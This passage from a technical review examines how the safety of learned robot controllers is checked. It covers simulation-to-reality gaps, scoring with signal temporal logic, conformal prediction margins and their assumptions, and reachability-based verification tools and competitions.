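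Curcio and colleagues then tested the networks on hardware. On a cartpole, they started the cart at three distances from its target, with and without a powerful fan blowing. A network trained with added noise settled in under two seconds in all six settings, while the linear controller took more than 18 seconds in five of them. In a flight cage measuring 4 by 4 by 2.5 metres, the noise-trained network also tracked waypoints most accurately, and the linear controller failed when the fan was on.

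These hardware tests go beyond the certificate, which covers only starting states drawn uniformly from the ellipsoid, the noise the team programmed, and the physics of one simulator, with no fan. They show that the simulator was good enough for these tasks on these two machines. The paper doesn't give the number of hardware trials, so we can't calculate a failure bound from them.

A certified network can still perform poorly outside the simulator in which it was checked. The network trained without noise passed the same simulated check with almost the same score, yet it needed at least 14 seconds to settle the real cartpole. Two drone networks from the first stage of training had also passed a 1% check on their smaller region, but neither completed the course in a more detailed simulator from the drone's manufacturer. The course may have taken them outside the region where they had passed.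 Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the verified region is a useful sign of readiness, which is plausible, but their evidence comes from only two robots. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) has since applied this kind of training and checking to small robot controllers.

### Scoring a policy from the outside

A regulator usually can't retrain a policy or look inside it. Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, designed a procedure for that situation. The regulator writes safety rules in signal temporal logic, computes the robustness of each rollout, and tells the developer the average score, the worst score and the average severity of the violations. One rule for a small wheeled robot, with r for the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle, is

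□((r < 0.5) → ◇[0,50] (r ≥ 0.5))

The team wrote three rules for a TurtleBot3 robot and three for a policy that plays the racing game Mario Kart. One of the robot's rules is that whenever it comes within half a metre of an obstacle, it must move away within 50 time steps. A count of collisions would not detect a robot that lingers near obstacles without hitting them. The team scored 100 rollouts of each policy, and the developer then changed the training rewards and retrained.

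| Rule | Rollouts that satisfied it before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kart: stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% |
| Kart: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% | 99% |
| Kart: do not accelerate in a sharp turn | 87% | 95% |
| Robot: no long sharp turns | 9% | 36% |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| Robot: do not linger near obstacles | 45% | 67% |

The average gain is 39.5 percentage points. The abstract gives 43.8, which matches the other figures only if the turning rule improved by 53 points, as a caption states, rather than 27, as the table shows. The abstract also reports a 27% improvement in smooth driving for the physical robot, but this figure comes from simulation. Sakano and colleagues describe a smoother path for the physical robot but report no satisfaction rate for it. They also observed that it turned more often than the simulated robot.

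The retrained kart broke the track rule in only one run out of 100, but that violation was as severe as the worst one before retraining. Violations of the acceleration rule became rarer but more severe on average. One failure in 100 is compatible with a true rate of 4.7%, and the result applies only to one empty track, because every run used the same environment. Sakano and colleagues say that their method does not address coverage or rare events. Developers can use it to identify which rules to work on, but it does not guarantee that the resulting policy is safe.

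### What the gap does to a bound

Suppose a simulated check has shown that failures occur in at most a fraction ε of rollouts. To carry this over to reality, one needs a measure of how much the two worlds differ. Total variation distance is a common choice:

d = max over events A of | P_sim(A) − P_real(A) |

An event is any set of rollouts, such as all those with a collision. No event can differ in probability by more than d, so in particular

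P_real(failure) ≤ P_sim(failure) + d ≤ ε + d

If the failure rate in simulation is at most ε = 0.1%, and the gap between simulator and reality can add at most d = 5%, the real failure rate may be as high as 5.1%. Ten times as many simulated runs could reduce ε to 0.01%, but the upper bound would still be 5.01%. Once ε is well below d, more simulation barely lowers this bound.

In simple cases d is easy to work out. If a simulator is perfect except that it leaves out wet floors, and one floor in 200 is wet, d is at most 0.5%. The cart from the earlier sections fails on every wet floor, so wet floors raise its failure rate by the full 0.5 percentage points.

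The distance d is usually unknown, and total variation is a very strict way to measure it. If every real camera image contains sensor noise and no simulated image does, no simulated rollout ever matches a real one. Then d equals 1 and the bound is useless, even if the noise never affects the braking.

Vincent and colleagues compare simulation and reality only by their outcomes. For failures, they need an α such that the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most α, and they add α to the bound on the simulated rate. They tested this on a simulated walking robot by misstating how much its starting position varied. The bounds held with the promised confidence whenever the mismatch was within α. They acknowledge that choosing α may be difficult.

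If the simulator shows almost no collisions, a tester can only show that α is at most 1% by showing that the real cart collides in at most about 1% of approaches. That takes 299 physical trials without a collision, which already bound the real collision rate without the simulator. If the floor or the policy changes, α may change too.

### Pairing simulated and real trials

Instead of assuming a value for the gap, a tester can measure it on a few trials and correct for it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their method SureSim. They run n trials on the robot, recreate each one in simulation, and add N further simulated trials. In its simplest form, the estimate of real performance is

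average of the N simulated scores + average of (real − simulated) over the n pairs

If the simulated average is 0.70 and the robot scores on average 0.10 lower than its simulated twin, the estimate is 0.60. This correction removes the simulator's bias, whatever its cause. The method then gives the estimate a confidence interval that is valid for a finite number of trials.

The team tested a robot arm on picking up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. Its simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 pairs of real and simulated trials and 700 extra simulations, the 90% confidence interval for its average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. SureSim saved over 25% of the effort needed to get an equally narrow interval using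 only real trials. For a general-purpose policy called π₀, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%.

When the team left out one difficult starting position for π₀, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The differences between real and simulated scores then varied more than the real scores, so correcting for them added noise. Even with a good simulator, the benefit of more simulations levels off because the correction still depends on 60 physical trials. Increasing the simulations from 5,000 to 50,000 gained almost nothing.

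The extra simulated objects came from an online collection, because no large set of real objects with matching 3D models exists. The guarantee assumes that real and simulated objects come from the same distribution, and Badithela and colleagues could meet this assumption only approximately.

SureSim helps estimate average performance but does little to bound the rate of rare accidents. Suppose all 60 physical trials finish without failure, as the simulator predicted. These results show, with 95% confidence, that the simulator and the robot disagree at most 4.9% of the time. This is a sound way to get a value for α, but the physical trials alone already bound the robot's failure rate at 4.9%, so the simulator does not tighten that bound.

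### Video models as simulators

A physics simulator takes a lot of work to set up. Badithela and colleagues had to scan the room, calibrate the cameras and tune the lighting. A learned video simulator needs much less preparation for each scene. It takes a starting image and the robot's next actions and generates the video that should follow. The policy chooses its next actions based on the generated images, and those actions go back into the simulator.

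Google DeepMind's robotics team adapted its video generator Veo 2 to simulate robot trials, and *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares the results with more than 1,600 physical trials. Eight versions of a policy controlled a two-armed robot in five tasks, and people judged each eight-second video as a success or a failure. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. The team also changed backgrounds, added soft toys and swapped in unfamiliar objects. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce success the most, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86.

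Later papers report higher correlations. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies over 540 evaluations, but its simulator received each policy's action sequence along with the first image, so simulator errors could not affect the policy's later actions. *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 for three policies on four tasks, using a simulator in which the policy does respond to generated images.

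Predictions can correlate highly with real success rates even when α is large, because a high correlation only requires the points to lie close to a straight line. A simulator that predicted success rates of 45%, 50% and 55% for policies that actually achieve 60%, 75% and 90% would have a correlation of 1. Simulators also err in different directions. Veo made tasks too hard, while both simulators tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made them too easy.

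The second error is the dangerous one for safety. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "outcome preservation" for the requirement that a generated video end in the same success or failure as the real run. Video models often violate it by showing a successful grasp when the real gripper missed. *DreamTrue* (2026) reduced the average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points by training against such mistakes. Even if 7.08 points were used as α, no simulated result could bound the failure rate below 7%. This figure is also an average over 24 conditions, and it measures error relative to a physics simulator, not a real robot.

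Realistic images do not make a simulator reliable. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared seven video models and found that following the robot's actions faithfully over a long run mattered more than visual quality. A simulator that matches reality for known policies may also fail to do so for a new one. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a new controller may reach states the simulator has not learned, or exploit one of its errors. Training a policy to do well in such a simulator would amount to searching for those errors.

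Video simulators are easier to justify when they are used to find failures, because a physical test can confirm or dismiss each failure found in simulation, even if α is unknown. The Veo team edited hazards into images of the robot's table and simulated what the policy would do. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still on the keyboard. The team then staged these scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

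## Conformal prediction and its conditions

Trial counts and simulations give a failure rate for the robot as a whole. Conformal prediction uses similar counting to put an error margin around each of the robot's predictions, which the robot can take into account when deciding whether to brake. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) recommend it for learned robots because it needs no assumptions about the network or the shape of its error distribution. However, it does need an assumption about how past and future errors are related, and this assumption often fails for robots.

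### From past errors to a margin

Suppose the cart has a network that predicts how far away a person will be one second later. The dangerous mistake is to predict too much distance. Split conformal prediction, the most common version, limits that mistake in four steps:

1. Freeze the network and record K approaches that played no part in its training.
2. For each approach, compute the error, which is the predicted distance minus the true one.
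3. Choose a miss rate δ, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one in position ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Subtract that error from every later prediction.

With 99 calibration errors and a 5% miss rate, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.3 m and the network later predicts that the person is 1.5 m away, the cart plans for 1.2 m. The person will be at least that far away with 95% probability.

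*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. If the new error is ranked with the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This holds even for a bad network, but its large errors produce a large margin, perhaps so large that the cart hardly moves.

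A 5% miss rate requires at least 19 calibration cases. With 18, the margin would have to be the 19th smallest error, which does not exist, so the margin becomes infinite.

The cart usually needs more than one prediction. If it predicts the distance at 20 moments over the next two seconds, a 95% margin at each moment does not guarantee 95% coverage for all of them together. The chance of at least one miss is no more than the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), so a 5% total allows each moment a 5% / 20 = 0.25% chance of a miss. That requires at least 399 calibration cases, and with exactly 399 the margin at each moment is the largest calibration error for that moment, so a single unusual case can determine it.

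Keeping only the largest error over all 20 moments of each approach reduces the number of approaches needed to 99. The 95th smallest of these errors is then the margin for the whole two seconds. The drawback is that every moment gets the same margin, although predictions a tenth of a second ahead are usually much more accurate than predictions two seconds ahead.

### Exchangeability

The ranking argument works only if the old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, but they are not independent because each card dealt changes which cards are left.

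If engineers calibrate the cart in summer daylight and run it on winter evenings, the new errors will tend to be larger than most of the calibration errors, and the 95% guarantee no longer holds. Retraining the network has a similar effect, because the calibration errors came from the old network. Successive video frames are also a problem because they show the same person under the same lamp, so 99 frames from one approach are much closer to one calibration case than to 99.

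### What the 95% is an average over

Coverage is the probability that the margin holds in a new case. The cart's 95% is an average over new approaches and over all the sets of 99 calibration approaches that the engineers might have recorded, but they record one set and keep it. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives the distribution of coverage for a fixed calibration set, which for the cart is Beta(95, 5). By that formula, about 44% of calibration sets produce a margin that fails more than 5% of the time, and one in 20 produces a margin that fails more than 9% of the time.

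Engineers who want confidence in their particular calibration set can use a larger error from the ranking as the bound. Using the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th gives a 96% chance that the miss rate is at most 5%. Testers use the same binomial calculation to bound a failure rate from physical trials, counting collisions instead of misses.

Neither version guarantees coverage in a particular situation. Suppose that in 3% of approaches someone steps out from behind a shelf, and the network always overestimates the distance in these cases by more than the 0.3 m margin. In the other 97%, the margin holds 98% of the time. Overall coverage is still 0.97 × 0.98, or about 95%, as certified.

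Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, notes that no finite calibration set, however large, can guarantee coverage in every individual situation without assumptions about the data. Colombo proves a much weaker guarantee. If average coverage is 95%, situations that make up at least 90% of cases have coverage of at least 50%. The bound allows coverage of zero in the worst 5% of cases.

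The engineers could calibrate separately for approaches near shelves, but they would first have to realise that shelves matter, and the cart would have to detect such an approach before making its prediction. A separate margin for step-outs would require at least 19 of them. Because step-outs occur in 3% of approaches, the engineers would have to record about 630 approaches.

### When the margin changes the data

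Engineers usually collect calibration data before the robot uses any margin. Once the cart subtracts 0.3 m from its predictions, it brakes earlier. People may then walk in front of it more readily, so the network, trained on data from people who kept clear, makes different errors. Recalibrating gives a new margin, which changes the cart's driving again.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured this effect with simulated vehicles that predict and avoid each other. With three vehicles, a margin calibrated once for a 10% miss rate missed 40.4% of the time. With two vehicles and a 15% target, the margin missed only 0.3% of the time, and the vehicle was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. So the shift can make a margin far too small or far too large. A miss does not necessarily cause a collision, and only 2.33% of the three-vehicle runs ended in one.

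The repair is to recalibrate with the new margin in use, and repeat until the margin stops changing. This provably works if each change in the margin leads to a smaller change in the next round. In the three-vehicle test, the miss rate fell to 11.0%, or to 7.1% when the predictor was also retrained each round. But without retraining, the margins started to change again when the process continued, which suggests that the condition did not hold. The guarantee applies only once the margin has stopped changing, so it doesn't cover the runs needed to reach that point.

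Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, designed a method that protects every update. They start with a margin r that they assume is large enough, run the robot many times, and compute the margin q that those runs needed. If changing the margin by 1 cm can change a pedestrian's path by at most κ cm, the next margin r′ must satisfy

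r′ ≥ q + κ |r′ − r|

With r = 2 m, q = 0.5 m and κ = 0.25, the smallest safe margin is 0.8 m. This is 0.3 m more than q, to allow for any change in the pedestrian's behaviour caused by shrinking the margin by 1.2 m.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, this rule kept coverage at the 90% target while the margin shrank. Coverage fell to near zero when the team calibrated only once, and also in the early updates when they recalibrated each time but left out the κ term. In a second simulation, with drones, every method avoided all collisions because the other drones had learned to keep out of the way. The team set κ to 0.6 for the drones. Their proof that the margin settles does not cover a value that high, but the margin did settle in this simulation.

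The weak point is the limit κ, which nobody has measured for real pedestrians. There may be no such limit for a person who freezes when a car comes within a certain distance, because a tiny change in the car's path can produce a large change in the person's. Each update also has a 5% chance of relying on an unrepresentative batch, so the chance of at least one such batch over 20 updates could be as high as 64%.

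Robots that work as a team also affect each other through their margins. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) adds a similar allowance for the whole team, which requires assuming a limit on how much any robot's margin can change the others' errors. Without the allowance, coverage in a simulated formation of ground robots and drones fell below the 90% target and more robots collided. Letting each robot adjust its own margin and ignore the others also eventually failed for the drones.

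*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) avoids the loop by calibrating only on the acceleration of the car in front, which the robot is assumed not to influence. The controller met its safety criterion in 99.97% of 10,000 simulated trials, against a required 85%, and could accelerate harder than a worst-case controller. However, both the proof and the simulation assume that the front car's acceleration at each time step is independent of the one before, whereas a real driver who is braking hard will probably still be braking a moment later.

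Tabbara and colleagues calibrate the point at which a robot switches to a learned fallback controller. Because switching changes which states the robot visits, they then freeze the combined controller and certify it on new rollouts. This assumes only that the new starting situations come from the same distribution as those in deployment, and it does not need κ. It is the easiest of these repairs to defend for a policy that nobody can analyse. However, the result is just a failure bound from fresh trials. It requires as many trials as any such bound, and it is no longer valid if people later change how they behave around the robot.

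### A test in which the assumptions failed

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions of conformal prediction on two simulated cars. A small car drove round a square of corridors using distance readings from a laser scanner, and a race car shared a track with other vehicles. A network predicted each car's path five steps ahead, and conformal prediction supplied a margin that had to cover the error in the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle in 90% of cases. The team then removed laser beams, added noise or put more vehicles on the track.

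They also tested robust conformal prediction, which widens the margin to allow for a limited shift between the calibration errors and the new ones. The user must set the limit in advance, and it must be smaller than the miss rate, here 0.1. They set it to 0.08 for the small car and 0.03 for the race car. The estimated shift, measured as a total variation distance, was at least 0.14 in every setting, including the unaltered ones, so no permitted limit would have been large enough. Standard conformal prediction assumes exchangeable data, and that assumption did not hold either.

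| Setting | Coverage, standard | Coverage, robust |
|---|---|---|
| Small car, unaltered | 92% | 41% |
| Small car, five laser beams missing | 88% | 37% |
| Small car, strongest noise | 72% | 37% |
| Race car, one other vehicle (unaltered) | 83% | 52% |
| Race car, five other vehicles | 64% | 39% |

Across all settings, with and without retraining the predictor, 33 of 36 coverage figures were below 90%. The standard method's result is easy to believe, but the robust method's is odd. A margin that allows for shift should be at least as wide as one that doesn't, so the broken assumption can't by itself explain why the robust method covered less. The race-car study also had only 67 usable unaltered runs, and the team set aside 15% of them, about ten, for calibration. With so few calibration runs, some of the estimated shift may be noise.

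Lin and colleagues prefer adaptive conformal prediction, which widens the margin after every miss and narrows it slightly after every success. It does not require exchangeability, but it guarantees only that the average miss rate approaches the target over a long time. At the study's settings, the average miss rate over T steps can exceed the 10% target by up to 21/T, so it takes about 210 steps to rule out a miss rate above 20%, and a single run of the small car lasted at most 200 steps. The guarantee also allows misses to cluster at the worst moments.

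The adaptive margin alone did not produce good warnings. With five laser beams missing, it predicted 56% of the safety violations, the same as the standard method. Retraining the predictor on its own mistakes raised this to 94%, but about a quarter of the alarms were then false.

### Correcting a learned reachable tube

The same statistics can correct small errors in a neural network's safety analysis. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes a reachable tube, the set of starting states from which a system cannot avoid a collision. Exact computation becomes impractical beyond about five state variables, so researchers train a network to approximate the tube. The network gives each starting state a score, and a positive score is supposed to mean that the state is safe.

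Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, correct for the network's errors by raising the required score above zero to discard doubtful states, then testing those that remain. They draw N starting states at random from the remaining set, simulate each one under the learned safety controller, and count the k that end in a collision. The Clopper–Pearson formula then gives the upper limit ε on the unsafe fraction, with a chosen risk β of a misleading sample in place of 5%. Lin and Bansal show that conformal prediction gives the same result.

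In 3,684,118 simulations of three cars avoiding each other, a system with nine state variables, 731 ended in a collision. This result certifies 99.979% of the set as safe at 90% confidence. The paper usually sets β to 10⁻¹⁶, which makes the risk of an unlucky sample negligible and adds little computation when simulations run this fast. An earlier method certified only sets in which no sampled state led to a collision. Accepting 99.974% safety instead of 99.999% allowed the new method to certify a set about 45% larger.

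They can also retrain the network on simulated outcomes, with a much heavier penalty for overestimating safety than for underestimating it. For a rocket that had to land without entering forbidden zones, the original network yielded no region that was 99.99% safe, but the retrained network yielded a usable one.

The guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the starting states in the set lead to a collision within the fixed time horizon. This fraction is measured under the distribution that the tester sampled from, and the guarantee holds only if the learned controller is in charge and the equations of motion are exact. It does not certify any individual starting state, and the unsafe ones may all lie close together, for example where the cars begin nearest to each other. The simulations included no disturbances, such as wind or a slippery road. In the three-car example,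 one controller steers all three cars, so the 99.974% does not apply if a person is driving one of them.

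## Proofs that compute every state the robot can reach

A reachability proof covers every case, including the fraction that methods that sample starting states always miss. It computes a set that contains every state the closed loop can enter, called the reachable set, and checks that no state in it is unsafe. Programmers use the same idea to show, for example, that a program never deadlocks, as Manganaris and colleagues explain. For a robot, the proof requires the equations of motion and a range for everything uncertain in them.

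Suppose the cart is moving at 1.9 to 2.1 m/s when it starts to brake, and the floor allows a deceleration of at least 2 m/s². The stopping distance v²/2a is longest at the highest speed and lowest deceleration, which give 2.1²/4, or 1.10 m. The policy brakes 1.2 m from the person, so the cart stops in time for every speed and floor in the range. If the floor allows as little as 1.5 m/s², the worst stopping distance is 1.47 m and the proof fails. It produces a counterexample in which the cart starts braking at 2.1 m/s on the worst floor and hits the person at 0.9 m/s.

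This worst case was easy to find because the policy makes one decision and a single formula describes what follows. A learned policy chooses a new action many times a second, and the input that makes a neural network behave worst can be anywhere in its input range. Verification software therefore computes what the network and the equations do to whole sets of states at once.

### Pushing a set through a small network

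Here is a policy small enough to check by hand. It reads the distance d to the person in metres and sets the cart's speed u in metres per second:

h₁ = ReLU(d), h₂ = ReLU(d − 1), u = h₁ − h₂

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Beyond 1 m from the person, the cart drives at 1 m/s. Closer in, its speed falls in proportion to the distance. The policy updates the speed every half second, so the next distance is

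d′ = d − 0.5u

Suppose the cart starts between 0.8 and 1.2 m away. Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, pushes a lower and an upper limit through the network one layer at a time:

1. h₁ is between 0.8 and 1.2.
2. d − 1 is between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ is between 0 and 0.2.
3. u is between 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and 1.2 − 0 = 1.2.

The policy's speeds range only from 0.8 to 1.0 m/s. The computed range contains all of these speeds, so it is sound. It is three times too wide because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary separately, although both depend on the same distance.

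The program then feeds the set of speeds into the equation of motion. The shortest possible next distance is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 m and the longest is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 m. The program repeats the calculation from each new range.

| Time | True distances (m) | Interval bounds (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 0.5 s | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| 1.0 s | 0.2 to 0.35 | −0.25 to 0.8 |
| 1.5 s | 0.1 to 0.175 | −0.65 to 0.8 |

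After one second, the computed set includes negative distances, which would mean a collision, so the program cannot certify the policy. The policy is still safe, because within 1 m of the person the cart covers half the remaining distance at each step and never reaches them. The proof fails because the error at each step carries into the next, and after two steps it is too large.

### Keeping the sets tight

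A better method expresses each limit as a linear function of the starting distance, so that the program keeps track of which quantities move together. Over this range, the graph of h₂ lies above zero and below the straight line 0.5(d − 0.8). The speed u is therefore between 0.5d + 0.4 and d. Substituting these limits into the equation of motion gives

0.5d ≤ d′ ≤ 0.75d − 0.2

For d between 0.8 and 1.2 m, d′ is between 0.4 and 0.7 m, which is exactly the true range. From then on, h₂ is zero and the distance halves at each step, so the proof holds for any number of steps. In larger networks the straight lines fit less well, and some error remains at every layer.

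*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes both methods for systems with many steps. Its "symbolic" version writes the bounds in terms of the starting state and the errors introduced at each step, which preserves correlations over time that intervals lose. The symbolic version runs the interval method first, because a straight line can bound a curve only over a known range. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, treats the policy and the dynamics as one function, bounds a single step of it, and repeats the step to build a tube of reachable states.

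Another remedy is to divide the starting range into pieces and bound each one separately. If the cart's 40 cm range is cut into four pieces, the distances computed with plain intervals are all at least 10 cm after one second, so the two-step proof succeeds. But each additional step requires about three times as many pieces, because the computed width grows by 50% while the true distance halves. A proof for five seconds would need about 16,000 pieces, while the linear method needs only one. If the program has to divide the ranges of several state variables, the total number of pieces is the product of the numbers for each variable.

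Branch-and-bound divides the range only where needed. The program bounds the whole range, accepts it if the bound is good enough, and otherwise splits it and tries again on each part. It can also split on whether a particular ReLU is active. For the cart, this treats distances above and below 1 m separately, so the graph of h₂ has no bend within either part.

A program can also work backwards from a chosen set of states, such as collisions, to find the states that lead to it. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis and reports better performance than existing methods. According to its introduction, most methods only work forwards, and even this is hard when both the network and the dynamics are nonlinear.

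### Verifying the network alone

Many published results on neural network verification cover only the network, without any dynamics. A typical result shows that the output stays within some limit for every input in some range. For example, a verifier can prove that the small policy never commands more than 1 m/s. Whether the cart hits anyone also depends on the update rate and how the cart responds.

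The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, gives every tool the same networks and properties. The organisers run the tools on standard hardware, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In the 2025 edition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95%, by either proving the property or finding an input that violates it, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor.

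| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generator joined to a distance estimator | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| Image classifier (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

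Tools for verifying the aircraft networks, which have 300 neurons each, have become much faster. When researchers first checked these properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 checks within a limit of about two minutes per check.

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only one pixel, and the image generators have only five inputs to vary. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observe that verification methods are limited either by the number of neurons or by the number of inputs that can change. The solve rates also depend on the choice of problems, since the designers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer sets removed problems that a simple method could prove.

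The transformer result matters most for robots, because vision-language-action models are built from transformers. The tested transformers had only two or three layers, and the best tool still left more than a third of their problems unsolved. A robot policy with three billion parameters is about 40,000 times as large as those transformers.

A verifier can also be wrong. One set of 50 problems contained only false properties, each with a deliberately hidden counterexample. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50, but two other tools, NeuralSAT and CORA, reported proofs for 12 and 18 of them. Kaulen and colleagues also found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples worked on one computer but not on another. The 30 false proofs drew no penalty under strict scoring, but all of them did when the organisers allowed for a rounding error of one millionth. The organisers eventually want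 tools to output proofs that another program can check.

SobolBox, another entrant, samples inputs and can report that a property is true when it finds no violation. With the same rounding allowance, 437 of its answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with none for α,β-CROWN.

### Verifying the closed loop

When the network controls a machine, the verifier has to analyse the whole feedback loop between them, and it can solve only much smaller problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest closed-loop competition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The controllers had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and the systems had at most 12 state variables. Every controller received the state directly instead of camera images.

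| System | State variables | Network layers | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | 5 s | Four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | Two tools proved it, in 135 and 412 s |
| Quadrotor reaching an altitude | 12 | 3 of 64 | 5 s | Two tools proved it, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 s | No proof |

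The 12 benchmarks contain 23 problems. CROWN-Reach, a closed-loop tool related to α,β-CROWN, settled 21 of them, and CORA settled 20 in their original form. The results were almost the same as the year before.

Most of the failures resemble the small cart example. Simulated docking runs looked stable, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". JuliaReach proved the docking property only after halving the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the safety rule, which limits speed by a nonlinear function of distance. In another benchmark, a cart balances a pole and the controller acts every 0.02 s, so a ten-second run has 500 steps. CORA could prove the property only after each starting range was cut to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume of starting states.

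Only six of the quadrotor's 12 variables vary at the start, which makes the problem smaller than the full count implies. CROWN-Reach still needed to split the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach's team could not get a proof until they shrank the set to a hundredth of its width in each of those six dimensions.

Training can make a controller easier to verify. The obstacle benchmark includes one network trained on single points, as is usual, and another trained on sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first network and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. For CROWN-Reach, the number of pieces fell from 640 to 25. A team that intends to prove something about a policy therefore has good reason to plan for verification before training.

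The tools also have to cover the time between control updates, because a robot could hit something and move away again before the next check. CROWN-Reach does this with Taylor models, which are polynomials with a guaranteed error limit. In the competition's standard set-up, the controller holds each command until the next update, but the immrax tool models the controller as reacting continuously. Because of this difference, immrax found a violation on a pendulum benchmark where the other three tools proved that the controller meets its specification. Both results can be correct, because they apply to different models of the same pendulum.

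### A game against the worst disturbance

In another benchmark, a pilot gets advice from small networks on whether to climb or descend to avoid a second aircraft, and can follow it with different accelerations. For one initial descent rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft stays clear if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. When the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closer together, both tools found a violation, so the proof does not extend to every pilot who follows the advice.

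Hamilton–Jacobi reachability treats this as a game. The robot chooses actions u to keep its safety margin as large as possible, and the disturbance chooses w to make it as small as possible, reacting to what the robot does. Let ℓ(x) be the margin in state x, such as the distance to the nearest person. The value V(x, t) is the smallest margin that will occur between time t and the end of the run, T, if both sides play perfectly. It satisfies

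min { ℓ(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w) } = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x)

Here f gives the equations of motion and ∇V is the slope of V in each state variable. The second expression in the braces is the rate at which V changes as the game proceeds. It must be zero unless the current margin is already the smallest, in which case V equals ℓ. A computer works backwards from the end time, where V is known. If V is positive, the robot can stay safe whatever the disturbance does, but if V is negative, the disturbance can force a collision.

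For the braking cart, the floor is the opponent and can choose any deceleration of at least 1.5 m/s² under full braking. If the run is long enough for the cart to stop, the solution is

V = d − v²/3

At 1.2 m and 2.1 m/s, V is −0.27 m, which means it is already too late for any policy to avoid contact. The earlier failed proof only showed that this policy is unsafe on the worst floor. The cart has to start braking more than 1.47 m away. If the person may also walk towards the cart at up to 0.5 m/s, they can cover another 0.7 m in the 1.4 seconds the cart takes to stop. The cart then needs more than 2.17 m to avoid contact while it is moving.

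The usual way to solve the equation is to store V on a grid that covers all states. With 100 values per variable, the cart's two variables need 10,000 grid points. The six variables of the car-following benchmark would need a trillion, or about eight terabytes for one copy of V. The quadrotor's 12 variables would need 10²⁴ points. The set-based tools avoid these memory requirements because they only track the states that one policy can reach from one starting set.

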